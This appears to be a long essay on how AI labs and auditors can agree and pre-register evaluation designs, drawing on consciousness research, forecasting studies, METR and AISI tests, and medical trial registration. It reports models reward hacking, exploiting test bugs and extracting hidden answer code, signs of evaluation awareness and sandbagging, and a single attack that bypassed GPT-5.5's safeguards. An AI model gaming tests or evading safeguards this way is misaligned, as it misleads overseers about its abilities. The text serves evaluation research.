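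*GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, a reply from the workspace side, lists several predictions that the data confirmed. It also objects that people could see every image clearly, so the study could not test the theory's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. The objection is correct, but it already applied when Dehaene endorsed the design. According to a press release on idw, a science news service, all the researchers had agreed beforehand to accept the outcome.

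They did accept much of it, in a narrow sense, but they disputed how much a failed prediction should count against the theory. Ferrante and colleagues had foreseen that theorists could revise their claims about brain regions and keep the mathematical or computational core. A lab could similarly accept that a model failed an evaluation but insist that the overall safety case still stands. The lab and auditors therefore need to agree in advance, for each test, which larger claim must be dropped or weakened if the model fails.

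People outside both camps also had objections. Zimmer (2025) reports in the *New York Times* that Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist who reviewed the paper, complained that the team had not specified exactly where in the brain it would test each prediction. Joel Snyder, a psychologist, argued that other theories could have generated the same predictions. Opponents can agree on a test that an informed third party would have faulted, and showing the design to such a person before starting would take little effort.

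The two camps are still working together. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further planned test in monkeys and mice. Its co-authors include Tononi and Lionel Naccache, a leading workspace theorist.

### Sceptics and worriers about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, applied the method to AI in 2023. Its forecasting tournament the year before had shown large disagreements between subject experts and generalist forecasters about risks to humanity. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people from both sides of the argument about AI.

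The worried group, all experts in the field, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong track records, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for cruxes, which were questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts the most.

Neither group moved much towards the other. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar auditor would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of roughly twenty.

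A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why a crux can matter so little. For each crux, participants forecast the risk twice, once assuming the answer was yes and once assuming it was no.

| | Chance that the answer is yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worrier | 40% | 23% | 18% | 20% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 0.75% | 0.05% | 0.12% |

The worrier and the sceptic are 19.9 points apart today. A "yes" would widen the gap to about 22.3, because the worrier would move further than the sceptic, and a "no" would narrow it to about 18. If the true chance of a "yes" is 25%, midway between their two estimates, the expected gap is 0.25 × 22.25 + 0.75 × 17.95, or about 19.0 points. Resolving the crux would therefore narrow the gap by about 0.9 of a point on average.

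If the two sides had given the same chance of a "yes" and that chance was right, the expected narrowing would have been zero, because each side's current forecast is already the probability-weighted average of its two conditional forecasts. A good crux therefore requires that the sides disagree about what will happen and that they change their forecasts substantially when they turn out to be wrong. The sceptic in the example fails the second condition.

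The groups were closer about the long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worriers a 40% chance, that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a large fall in population. Much of their disagreement was about timing, which evidence due by 2030 could hardly settle. The participants made these forecasts in the spring of 2023. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the journal version of the study. Its subtitle refers only to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, whereas the original report's subtitle refers to its "potential and pitfalls".

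### What the method achieves when nobody is persuaded

None of these studies ended with one side simply giving in. Lau told Zimmer that the Cogitate results did not seem to have "done anything to the theories". Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who admired the study, thought the most anyone could hope for was that "other people may change their minds".

For an audit, that may be enough. Scientists can disagree for decades with little harm to anyone else, but a lab has to decide whether to release a model. Its board, regulators and customers are the ones who need an answer, and a test that both sides called fair beforehand helps them a good deal. If the lab has also said what it will do after each possible result, it can act on the result even if it isn't persuaded.

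The studies also produced results that readers can use without taking a side. The 1988 experiments traced a conflict to its cause, and the 2001 experiments narrowed both claims. The Forecasting Research Institute's work is the weakest case, since it mostly established that the two groups had no short-term evidence to argue about. Even that is worth learning before anyone spends two months on evaluations that neither side would act on.

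### Writing the test for an audit

METR has expressed doubt about whether Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 would catch misaligned behaviour. The two could test this together by planting misbehaviours and measuring how many the assessment catches. This question is narrower than the overall level of risk, which would be a poor subject for a joint test for the reason the forecasters discovered.

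Suppose that a lab and an auditor prepare 20 copies of a model and train each copy to misbehave in a different way. They also train ten of the copies to behave well whenever they recognise a test. The lab's assessment team then examines all 20 without knowing what is wrong with any of them. Before it starts, each side signs a statement:

- The lab: "We expect to catch at least 16. If we catch 10 or fewer, we will withdraw the claim that a clean result from this assessment is evidence of low risk until we have improved it and repeated this test."
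- The auditor: "We expect the lab to catch 10 or fewer. If it catches at least 16, we will stop discounting its clean results because of evaluation awareness, for behaviours of these kinds."

Each statement gives a prediction, the result that would defeat it, and what follows for the larger claim. The two sides can check in advance that the test separates their views. If each catch is independent of the others, an assessment with a true catch rate of 50% has less than a 1% chance of catching 16 or more such behaviours, while one with a true rate of 85% has about an 83% chance. If the score is from 11 to 15, neither side has to concede, and each could then propose one more test under Kahneman's fourth rule.

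The auditor can still reasonably object that misbehaviour planted by training may be easier to find than misbehaviour that arises by itself. The auditor should record this objection before the test, with an estimate of how much it would weaken a good score. If the auditor first raised it after a score of 18, it would look like the workspace camp's complaint about visible images.

Some disputes would not get past the second step. In the argument over whether AI had doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, the two sides privately held almost the same view of the July models. If they had written those views down, they would have seen that they disagreed mainly about how to describe the number in public, and revising the wording could have helped with that more than running an experiment.

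### When one side owns the model

SIOP takes several conditions for success from the 1988 paper. The opponents must be willing to admit that they could be wrong, must not dislike each other, and must be curious about why their results conflict. A lab's researchers may meet all of these conditions while the company does not, because a concession can delay a product, unsettle investors or give a regulator a statement to quote. Whoever signs the lab's statement therefore needs authority over the release, or the company can ignore what its researchers concede.

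Money also affects which test the lab will agree to. Latham and Erez each risked some reputation on the result. A lab that stands to lose months of revenue has reason to hold out for a test it expects to pass, and it can usually outlast an auditor who needs its permission to start. If talks stall, the auditor's best protection is probably the right to publish both proposed designs, because a lab that turned down a reasonable test would then have to explain why.

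Auditors have interests as well. One that depends on a lab for fees or access may ask for too little, while one known for exposing problems may not want to report that a safeguard works. This is a reason to have the auditor, too, commit in writing to which results would make it concede. Drafters are more likely to forget the auditor's commitment than the lab's.

A different problem is that the lab owns the model. It also holds the computers the model runs on and the records of every earlier test, so it may already know how a proposed test will come out. A prediction made with that knowledge runs no risk of being wrong. In the 2001 study, by contrast, Mellers held the data, and in Cogitate neither camp owned what was being studied. The lab could be required to disclose any similar results before the two sides make their predictions, but the auditor can't easily check that the disclosure is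 complete. Using material the lab has never seen is safer. In the example above, the auditor or a neutral party could choose the 20 behaviours and train the copies on the lab's computers, out of the assessment team's sight.

Kahneman's sixth rule is the hardest to apply to AI labs. Few labs will give an outsider control of an unreleased model, or let an arbiter publish without them. They could more easily agree that the arbiter receives every transcript and score at the same time as the lab, which would at least prevent the lab from seeing a bad result first and stopping the test. Time is also a problem. Cogitate's organisers began planning in 2018 and published in 2025, while Transluce has six weeks at OpenAI. In six weeks, a lab and an auditor might manage one or two joint tests, so they should test the claims that matter most to the release decision.

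## Registering the claim, the system and the tests

A lab and an auditor need to write down the test they have agreed on in enough detail that an outsider could run and score it. Most of this detail becomes public only after a test, if at all. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists what an evaluation report should specify, including the claim, the tasks, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for misleading scores. The two sides could settle nearly all of this before the first run.

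### The claim

Nobody can test the statement "our model is safe to release", because no particular result would contradict it. A testable claim names the system, the task, the conditions and the result that would defeat it. For example: "With its safeguards off and 100 million tokens per attempt, this model cannot take over our test network without human help." (Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes.)

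The right conditions depend on the kind of claim. OpenAI distinguishes three:

- **Capability:** what a model can do when someone tries hard to get the best out of it. Testers should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have.
- **Comparison:** whether one model outperforms another. Testers should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and either share one harness or choose a standard set up front.
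- **Safeguards:** whether the protections withstand attack. Testers should mount the strongest attack that the adversary in question could manage, within a stated budget.

A score that supports one kind of claim may be useless for another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) caps attempts in one of its test suites at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the measure it uses to compare them. AISI acknowledges that the capped scores understate what models can do, so a lab can use them to compare models but shouldn't cite them as evidence that its model can't do something.

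OpenAI leaves out claims about misalignment, and says more work is needed on how the choice of harness affects tests of those claims. This is a large gap, because most of the claims Apollo Research is assessing at OpenAI are about misalignment.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. One of its 28 criteria requires a lab to state what evidence would have changed its conclusion. A lab that says a model is below a risk threshold must say which combination of results would have put it above. For full credit, the lab must also state whether it registered this interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

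McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented lab. Before testing, the lab tells AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, that it will raise the model's risk tier if at least three of five conditions hold. These include the model beating the average human expert on two or more benchmarks and attackers getting past its safeguards at least 40% of the time. A reader could check the lab's conclusion against these conditions in a few minutes.

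Read literally, though, the criterion gives full credit to a lab that admits it registered nothing, so an agreement should require the registration itself. A lab can also score highly with a bad test, because STREAM grades only how well the lab reports its tests.

### The system

A model's name does not identify which version was tested. AISI received two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. If a plan had named only "Mythos Preview", a lab could have cited the older version's results and an auditor the newer version's without either breaking the plan.

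The plan also needs to state which safeguards are on. Tests with safeguards show what ordinary users will encounter, while tests without them show what an attacker might get by bypassing them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend doing both. The two sides shouldn't assume that a test without safeguards shows the most a model can do. McCaslin and colleagues cite two tests in which an OpenAI model did better with its safeguards in place, perhaps because the training that removed them also damaged its abilities.

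Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, enforces the choice of model version with software that compares the identifier returned after every call with the registered one and stops if they differ. This catches accidental changes, but the company that runs the model controls the identifier, so it could hide a deliberate change. For a high-stakes test, the lab should record a fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and let someone check it on the lab's own computers.

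### Tasks, harness and budget

Benchmarks also change, so the plan should give the version, the number of tasks, and how testers will choose them if they don't use them all. For example, ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols, began as a multiple-choice test. OpenAI rewrote it with open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. OpenAI later found that an earlier version overestimated performance, and reran all its models on a corrected one.

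The harness can determine whether an ability shows up at all. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, which summarises earlier work when the record grows too long for the model to hold. An auditor whose harness lacks this feature will get a lower score, and the lab can fairly say that the test didn't measure the model's real ability. A lab that benefits from the lower score has less reason to mention the problem.

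The token budget also matters. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Getting this gain took no special skill, so a lab can't dismiss it as something only experts could achieve. A low score at 10 million tokens would support only the claim that the system can't do the task within that budget.

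Larger budgets don't help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks, and averaged the gains:

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Extended budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
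| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two programming benchmarks already had large budgets, so their small gains are weak evidence about whether a much larger increase would help. The HealthBench result is more informative, since 625 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks and varied widely between models.

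Newer models usually reach higher scores at large token budgets, so a budget that was ample last year may now be too small. AISI and the security firm Irregular found that, since November 2025, frontier models have been able to make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger on cyber tasks. Longer tasks also need larger budgets. According to The Decoder, AISI found that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long one. A budget that suits hour-long tasks could therefore be a thousand times too small for week-long ones.

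The lab and auditor can register several budgets and say which one decides the claim. Or they can agree to keep doubling the budget until a doubling raises the score by no more than an agreed amount, up to a maximum cost. If the score is still rising by more than that amount at the maximum, the lab may describe it only as a lower bound.

The plan should also state how many attempts the model gets and what feedback it gets between them. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit answers raised scores by 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points when they weren't. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. Feedback is realistic for hacking, where the attacker can often see whether an attack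 has worked, but less realistic for medical advice, where the person asking usually gets no such signal.

The two sides are likely to leave elicitation effort vague, because nobody knows beforehand which technique will help. They can still specify how many people will work on it, for how long, and when they must stop. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a sensible arrangement in which METR chooses and adjusts the harness on a small set of practice tasks, then does six runs of each task in a separate, larger set. If the auditor could keep adjusting the harness on the real tasks, it could stop whenever the score suited it.

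When testing safeguards, testers must put in as much effort as the attacker described in the claim would. AISI's expert testers found a single attack that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept applying the attack over long exchanges. A test plan that allowed only simple prompts would have missed this attack, and OpenAI could then have claimed more than the test supported.

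### Cheating, refusals and broken tasks

Scores can also mislead even when everyone follows the plan. OpenAI's clearest example is METR's test of GPT-5.4. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some successes came from reward hacking, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. If the threshold had been 8 hours, the decision whether to count those successes would have determined whether the model exceeded it.

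The choice mattered even more when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model exploited bugs in the tests, or used methods that the tasks forbade, more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR reported three estimates:

| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
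|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Because it already had a standard method, nobody could accuse it of picking 11.3 after seeing the alternatives. But a run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly, so counting that run as a failure may understate the model's ability. A better plan would require testers to close the loophole, rerun the task a set number of times, and publish both results. The plan should also specify the exact wording of the instructions, since METR thinks the wording affects how often models cheat.

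Refusals cause the opposite problem. A model that declines a task may still be able to do it, and if testers score the refusal as a failure, a dangerous model will look weak. The plan could require testers to repeat refused tasks on a version trained not to refuse, and to report how many tasks they repeated.

Contamination means that a model has seen the answers in training or can find them online during the test. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before working on it. A plan needs a rule for what happens if the model can, because otherwise each side will attribute the score to memorisation or ability depending on whether it likes the result.

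Some tasks are broken because, for example, a file is missing, the answer key is wrong, or a software repository contains the solution in its history. Testers have to be able to remove or repair such tasks, but this gives them an easy way to change a score. The person who decides on exclusions should therefore not know how the model did on the task, and each exclusion should apply to every model in the comparison.

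Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, is harder to write a rule for. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead the lab to block its release or remove its abilities, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of awareness that it was in an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. The two sides need to decide how far such awareness weakens a good result. They also need to agree that the auditor may read the model's reasoning, since the answers alone would not have revealed this awareness.

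For the network claim above, part of a completed plan might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Final version, identified by a fingerprint of its weights; safeguards off; highest reasoning setting |
| Tasks | 40 attacks, which a neutral draws at random from the auditor's pool of 80 |
| Harness | The lab's and the auditor's, both with compaction; the higher score decides |
| Budget | 100 million tokens per attempt, with results also given at 10 million |
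| Elicitation | Up to 150 hours of staff time on ten practice tasks, then no further changes |
| Scoring | Software checks whether the model controls the network; the model may check this too |
| Cheating | Two reviewers decide; testers close the loophole and run the task again |
| Exclusions | The neutral removes a task only if the reference solution fails |

### Stages, and changes to the plan

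Few auditors have a settled routine for writing such plans. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, offer one that combines pre-registration with a method from data mining. It has six phases:

1. Set the goals. The evaluators say what the evaluation is for, and then what they will measure.
2. Design the evaluation. They choose and justify the methods, and specify the analysis.
3. Plan the project, and submit everything so far to a repository that records the date.
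4. Collect the data, starting with a pilot.
5. Analyse the data.
6. Draw conclusions, and complete the registration with a final report that explains every deviation.

The registration can be private or public. Carro and colleagues prefer outside feedback at this stage because it discourages people from running a study first and registering it afterwards. Even small changes requested by a reviewer may mean that results someone has already collected no longer fit the plan.

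Their approach lets evaluators depart from the plan if they can explain why, and revise the analysis after a first look at the data. This is reasonable for a team that wants to understand its own system, but too lenient for a dispute, because either side can find a respectable reason for a change that happens to help it. An agreement could allow any change both sides consent to before anyone has seen results. After that, the auditor should always report the registered analysis, and put any new one beside it with the date and the reason for the change.

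Similarly, if a registered criterion turns out to be flawed, Zhang leaves the original file unchanged and creates a new version. Any results under the new version must flag the change. Readers can then see what the old rule would have given.

Carro and colleagues warn that PREP-Eval suits neither purely exploratory work nor very short timetables, which are common for tests just before a release. Labs and auditors could probably solve the timetable problem by writing the reusable parts (harness, scoring and rules on cheating) months ahead, leaving only the model version and the dates to fill in. The protocol also doesn't cover how to turn results into a decision about release. Other sciences have more evidence than AI does on whether pre-registration keeps people to their plans.

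### METR's comments on the gpt-oss tests

In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI asked outsiders to comment on its testing methods. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model like this one, so OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Its staff planned to train the model further for biological, chemical and cyber tasks and see whether it reached the "High" level in the company's Preparedness Framework.

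METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI had limited the review to improvements it could make within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. OpenAI reported adopting nine of the recommendations. METR's table shows eight, probably because METR thought OpenAI had only partly dealt with one of the urgent ones.

OpenAI had already tried the method on another model, o4-mini, and METR saw those preliminary results and transcripts. OpenAI then took METR's comments into account when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b, whose results would bear on the release. METR commented at about the best time, between the pilot and those results. The reviewers could see how the method worked in practice, and neither they nor OpenAI could choose changes based on gpt-oss-120b's results.

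Among other changes prompted by the comments, OpenAI added laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to the training data so that it more closely resembled ProtocolQA. This mattered because ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier model, o3, had not beaten the expert baseline. OpenAI reported that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the modified model did not reach High.

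But the review failed to establish what would count as High, which METR had also asked. OpenAI first answered that it used "a holistic process" that included test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again after seeing the published paper, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

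OpenAI may well have set these thresholds before testing, but outsiders can't tell. They learned of the thresholds only after the results were out, so the registration doesn't protect them against a change made along the way. METR was also unable to describe how the published paper differed from the earlier draft on this point, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. If OpenAI had given METR the criteria before the final runs, it could have kept them from the public and still shown that they hadn't changed.

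### Tests for a model that does not exist yet

Pre-registration works best when nobody can have seen the data. With an existing AI model this is hard to guarantee, because anyone with access can run the test in an afternoon, adjust the prompt and run it again. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way round this for researchers who use AI models to label data:

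1. Settle the procedure on current models.
2. Register it, with a rule for which future models qualify.
3. Wait for the first qualifying model to come out.
4. Run the registered procedure on that model and treat this as the result that counts.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, when presumably none were. In the other, models judged which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories, where the later day should win about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and looked for those that produced a false finding. The false finding failed to carry over to the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries.

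They then followed their own advice and registered the experiment on 25 March 2026. The first qualifying model turned out to be Grok 4.20. Seven combinations had produced a false finding on the previous model, and six of them did not produce one on Grok.

The diary result may slightly overstate how well the method works. Thomas and colleagues used 100 pairs of diaries and counted a result of 53% as a false finding. A fair coin gives at least 53 heads in 100 throws about 31% of the time, so some of these findings may have vanished by chance. The review task doesn't have this weakness and gave much the same result. Even so, about a quarter of the false findings survived, so checking with a new model is useful but doesn't rule out manipulation.

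In an audit, this would stop an auditor from adjusting a test until the current model fails, or a lab from adjusting it until the model passes. The hard part is writing the rule for which model qualifies. If the rule is vague, a lab could call an inconvenient release a minor update, or nominate a small model that it expects to pass. Thomas and colleagues advise making the rule precise enough for a third party to apply to any new release, and stating what happens if a model produces too many unusable answers or the company starts a new family of models.

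Labs need a stricter rule about dates than academics do. An outside researcher can't test a model before its release, but the lab may have used it internally for months by then. An agreement should therefore date a model from the end of its training or from its first internal use, not from its public launch. It could specify, for example, "the first general-purpose model that finishes training after 1 March and that the lab makes available to more than 100 employees."

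Thresholds can carry over in the same way. Ideally, METR would like labs to publish them and keep them unchanged between releases. New benchmarks make that difficult, so as a compromise METR suggests that labs update the thresholds regularly and share each update before running any evaluation that uses it.

### Would the lab train for the test?

Registering tests openly lets the lab train its model on them. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that METR's time horizons draw heavily on a set of tasks with published descriptions, and argues that a lab could raise its model's score by training on cybersecurity contests, which make up much of one range of task lengths. The post doesn't show that any lab has done this, but an auditor would be unwise to rely on a lab's restraint.

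How much this matters depends on the claim. A lab that wants to show its model can't hack has no reason to train it to hack better. It might instead train the model to refuse or fail the tasks in the test. Testers can look for this by rewording the tasks or using a version of the model that doesn't refuse. The danger is greater in tests of safeguards and behaviour, where the lab wants a good score and training on the test can produce one without making the model safer in other situations.

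Before agreeing to the test, the lab needs to see the claim, the harness, the budget, the scoring rules and how cheating will be treated, but not the test tasks themselves. It can judge those from a practice set that a neutral party draws at random from the same pool, and the neutral party can confirm that the two sets are similar in difficulty. If the lab finds the practice tasks unfair, it can say so before the real test begins.

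The auditor can also wait to show the lab the tasks until the lab has finished training and recorded the fingerprint of the weights, when it can no longer prepare that version for them. The tasks may still be useless for testing the next version, even if the auditor never shows them to anyone, because a lab that runs the model on its own servers can usually read the prompts in its logs. When METR tests open-weight models, it uses only hosting companies that keep no data from its private tasks. A lab may be unable to offer the same terms for a model under close monitoring, but it can promise not to train on the logs, and the auditor can replace some of the tasks each time.

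### Sealing a plan

An auditor who keeps the tasks secret has to show later that it didn't change them after seeing the results. A cryptographic hash makes this possible. SHA-256, a common type, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file or, in practice, make a different file that matches. To seal a plan:

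1. Put the tasks, prompts, scoring scripts and rules into one file.
2. Add a long random string. Without it, the lab could guess the contents of a short file. If the file held only a pass mark between 0 and 100, the lab could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.
3. Compute the hash, send it to the lab, and publish it somewhere that neither side controls and that records the date.
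4. Run the test.
5. Release the file, so that anyone can compute its hash and compare the two.

If the revealed file's hash matches the published one, the file existed when the auditor published the hash and hasn't changed since. An auditor could still publish hashes of ten different plans and reveal only the one that suited it, so the agreement should allow only one numbered hash per test. It should also say what happens if the auditor refuses to reveal the file, e.g. that neither side may cite the result.

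Zhang writes the hash into the registered file itself and has software recompute it whenever anyone saves a change to the project. This stops careless or silent edits, but someone with full control of a project can change both the file and the hash, and can rewrite the project's history, unless an outsider already has a copy.

The alternative is to lodge the whole plan with a third party, such as a government institute or someone neutral whom both sides choose. The third party can read the plan, confirm that it is complete, and point out a bad task before the test, none of which is possible with a hash alone. It can also release the plan if the auditor won't. But both sides have to trust it to keep the tasks secret and to be honest about the date it received the plan.

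| Method | What it proves to outsiders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private plan inside the lab | Nothing, unless they trust the lab | The lab can change it unseen |
| Published hash | The plan existed by that date and hasn't changed | Nobody else can judge the plan beforehand |
| Copy with a third party | The same, on the third party's word, and that someone else could read it | A leak, or a third party that isn't independent |
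| Public registration | The same as a hash, and anyone can criticise the plan | The lab can train for any tasks in it |

The two sides can combine these methods. They can publish the claim and the rules, give the tasks to a neutral third party, and publish a hash of the tasks so that even the third party can't change them unnoticed.

None of the methods proves that nobody had already run the test. An auditor that registers the plan before the lab gives it access to the model can't have tried the tasks on that model first. The lab has had access all along, so a neutral third party would have to check the lab's list of earlier tests against its computing logs. A test on a model that hasn't finished training is the safer choice.

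## Whether registration holds people to their plans

Medical journals began to insist on registered trials in the 2000s, and psychologists took up the practice about ten years later. Registered studies sometimes report far fewer successes than unregistered ones, as one would expect if researchers used to pick the results they liked. But two careful comparisons of plans with published papers found that in nearly nine studies out of ten, researchers departed from the plan without saying so.

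### Fewer successes, and several possible reasons

A clinical trial usually measures several outcomes, and the researchers are supposed to name one, the primary outcome, as the main test of the treatment. If they choose it after seeing the data, a useless treatment can look effective. Suppose a trial measures 12 unrelated outcomes and the treatment affects none of them. By the usual statistical standard, each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹², or about 26%.

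*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them, and none of the earlier ones.

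In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved a heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to treat those measures as primary, the success rate might have stayed close to half.

Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations. For example, about the same share of trials compared the treatment with a placebo in both periods, so the later treatments weren't tested against stronger alternatives. But ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had taken a larger part in designing the trials. Kaplan and Irvin therefore don't claim that registration caused the drop. In their list of trials, 18 of the 25 later ones first received funding before 2000, when the public registry opened, so researchers probably registered many of them partway through. Registering late could still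 have stopped researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it can't have improved the original design.

Psychology has a stricter form of registration called the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone collects data. Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The 96% figure is hard to believe because many psychology studies are too small to detect an effect reliably even when it exists.

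But registered reports differ from ordinary papers in other ways too. Journals publish them whatever the result, while an ordinary study that fails may never be published. Researchers may also choose the format for ideas they doubt. So the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from holding people to a plan.

van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, came closer to isolating that effect. They left out registered reports and matched 193 ordinary registered studies with unregistered ones on similar topics from the same year. The share of positive results was almost identical, at 69% for the registered studies and 68% for the others. The registered studies were larger, with a median sample of 216 against 116, and more of them had calculated in advance how large a sample they needed (55% against 23%). So registration went with better planning,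 but there was no sign that it stopped people from choosing their results.

This finding is weaker than it looks because van den Akker and colleagues counted nearly every result in the unregistered papers, including minor ones. Other researchers, who counted only the main hypothesis, usually found success rates of 79% to 96% in such papers. Still, the registered studies had all won a prize or a badge for registration, so if registration alone had a large effect, it should have appeared in them.

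Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, note that an early version of registered reports in parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers, produced fewer significant results than ordinary articles. This is a small piece of evidence, but if psychic powers don't exist, the difference can't be because the registered studies tested ideas that were less likely to be true. Together, these studies suggest that registration works best when someone approves the plan and promises to publish the outcome. For a lab and an auditor, the nearest equivalent is for both to approve a test before its first run and agree then to publish the result.

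### What happened when somebody checked

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that allows researchers to change outcomes if they declare and explain the change, so the team counted every declared change as correct.

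Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies that their papers didn't declare. The papers left out 45% of the planned secondary outcomes and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without declaring them. The team wrote a correction letter to the journal about each of these trials.

| Journal | Trials with a public protocol from before the start | Planned primary outcomes reported correctly | Correction letters published |
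|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 19 of 22 | 96% | 0 of 20 |
| *JAMA* | 7 of 13 | 82% | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 3 of 24 | 71% | 16 of 20 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 0 of 5 | 44% | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 0 of 3 | 25% | 2 of 2 |

The journals with more public protocols also reported primary outcomes more faithfully. This may be chance, since two of the journals had only eight trials between them. It may also come from the method, because the team relied on registry entries when there was no protocol, and researchers may have filled those in carelessly. But it fits the idea that people follow a plan more closely when readers can see all of it.

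The journals' replies show how little a public plan can achieve when nobody has the job of enforcing it. The *New England Journal* said any interested reader could compare the documents. The comparison took Goldacre and colleagues one to seven hours per trial, which few readers will spend. *JAMA* said inaccuracies in a registry were more a matter for the people overseeing it. Editors at *Annals* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", but Goldacre and colleagues had objected only to undeclared changes.

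These editors were also judging complaints about papers they had already approved. A lab or auditor that rules on its own deviations would have the same conflict of interest.

The *New England Journal* sent journalists a list of supposed errors in the work of Goldacre and colleagues, but its editors had confused a measurement in the fourth week of treatment with one taken four weeks after treatment ended. The team had made mistakes too, though it knew of only two among 756 discrepancies. Outsiders could find such mistakes because the team had put its working online. For one trial, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes, in two registries and a protocol, all from the same period. An agreement should therefore specify which document governs if two conflict.

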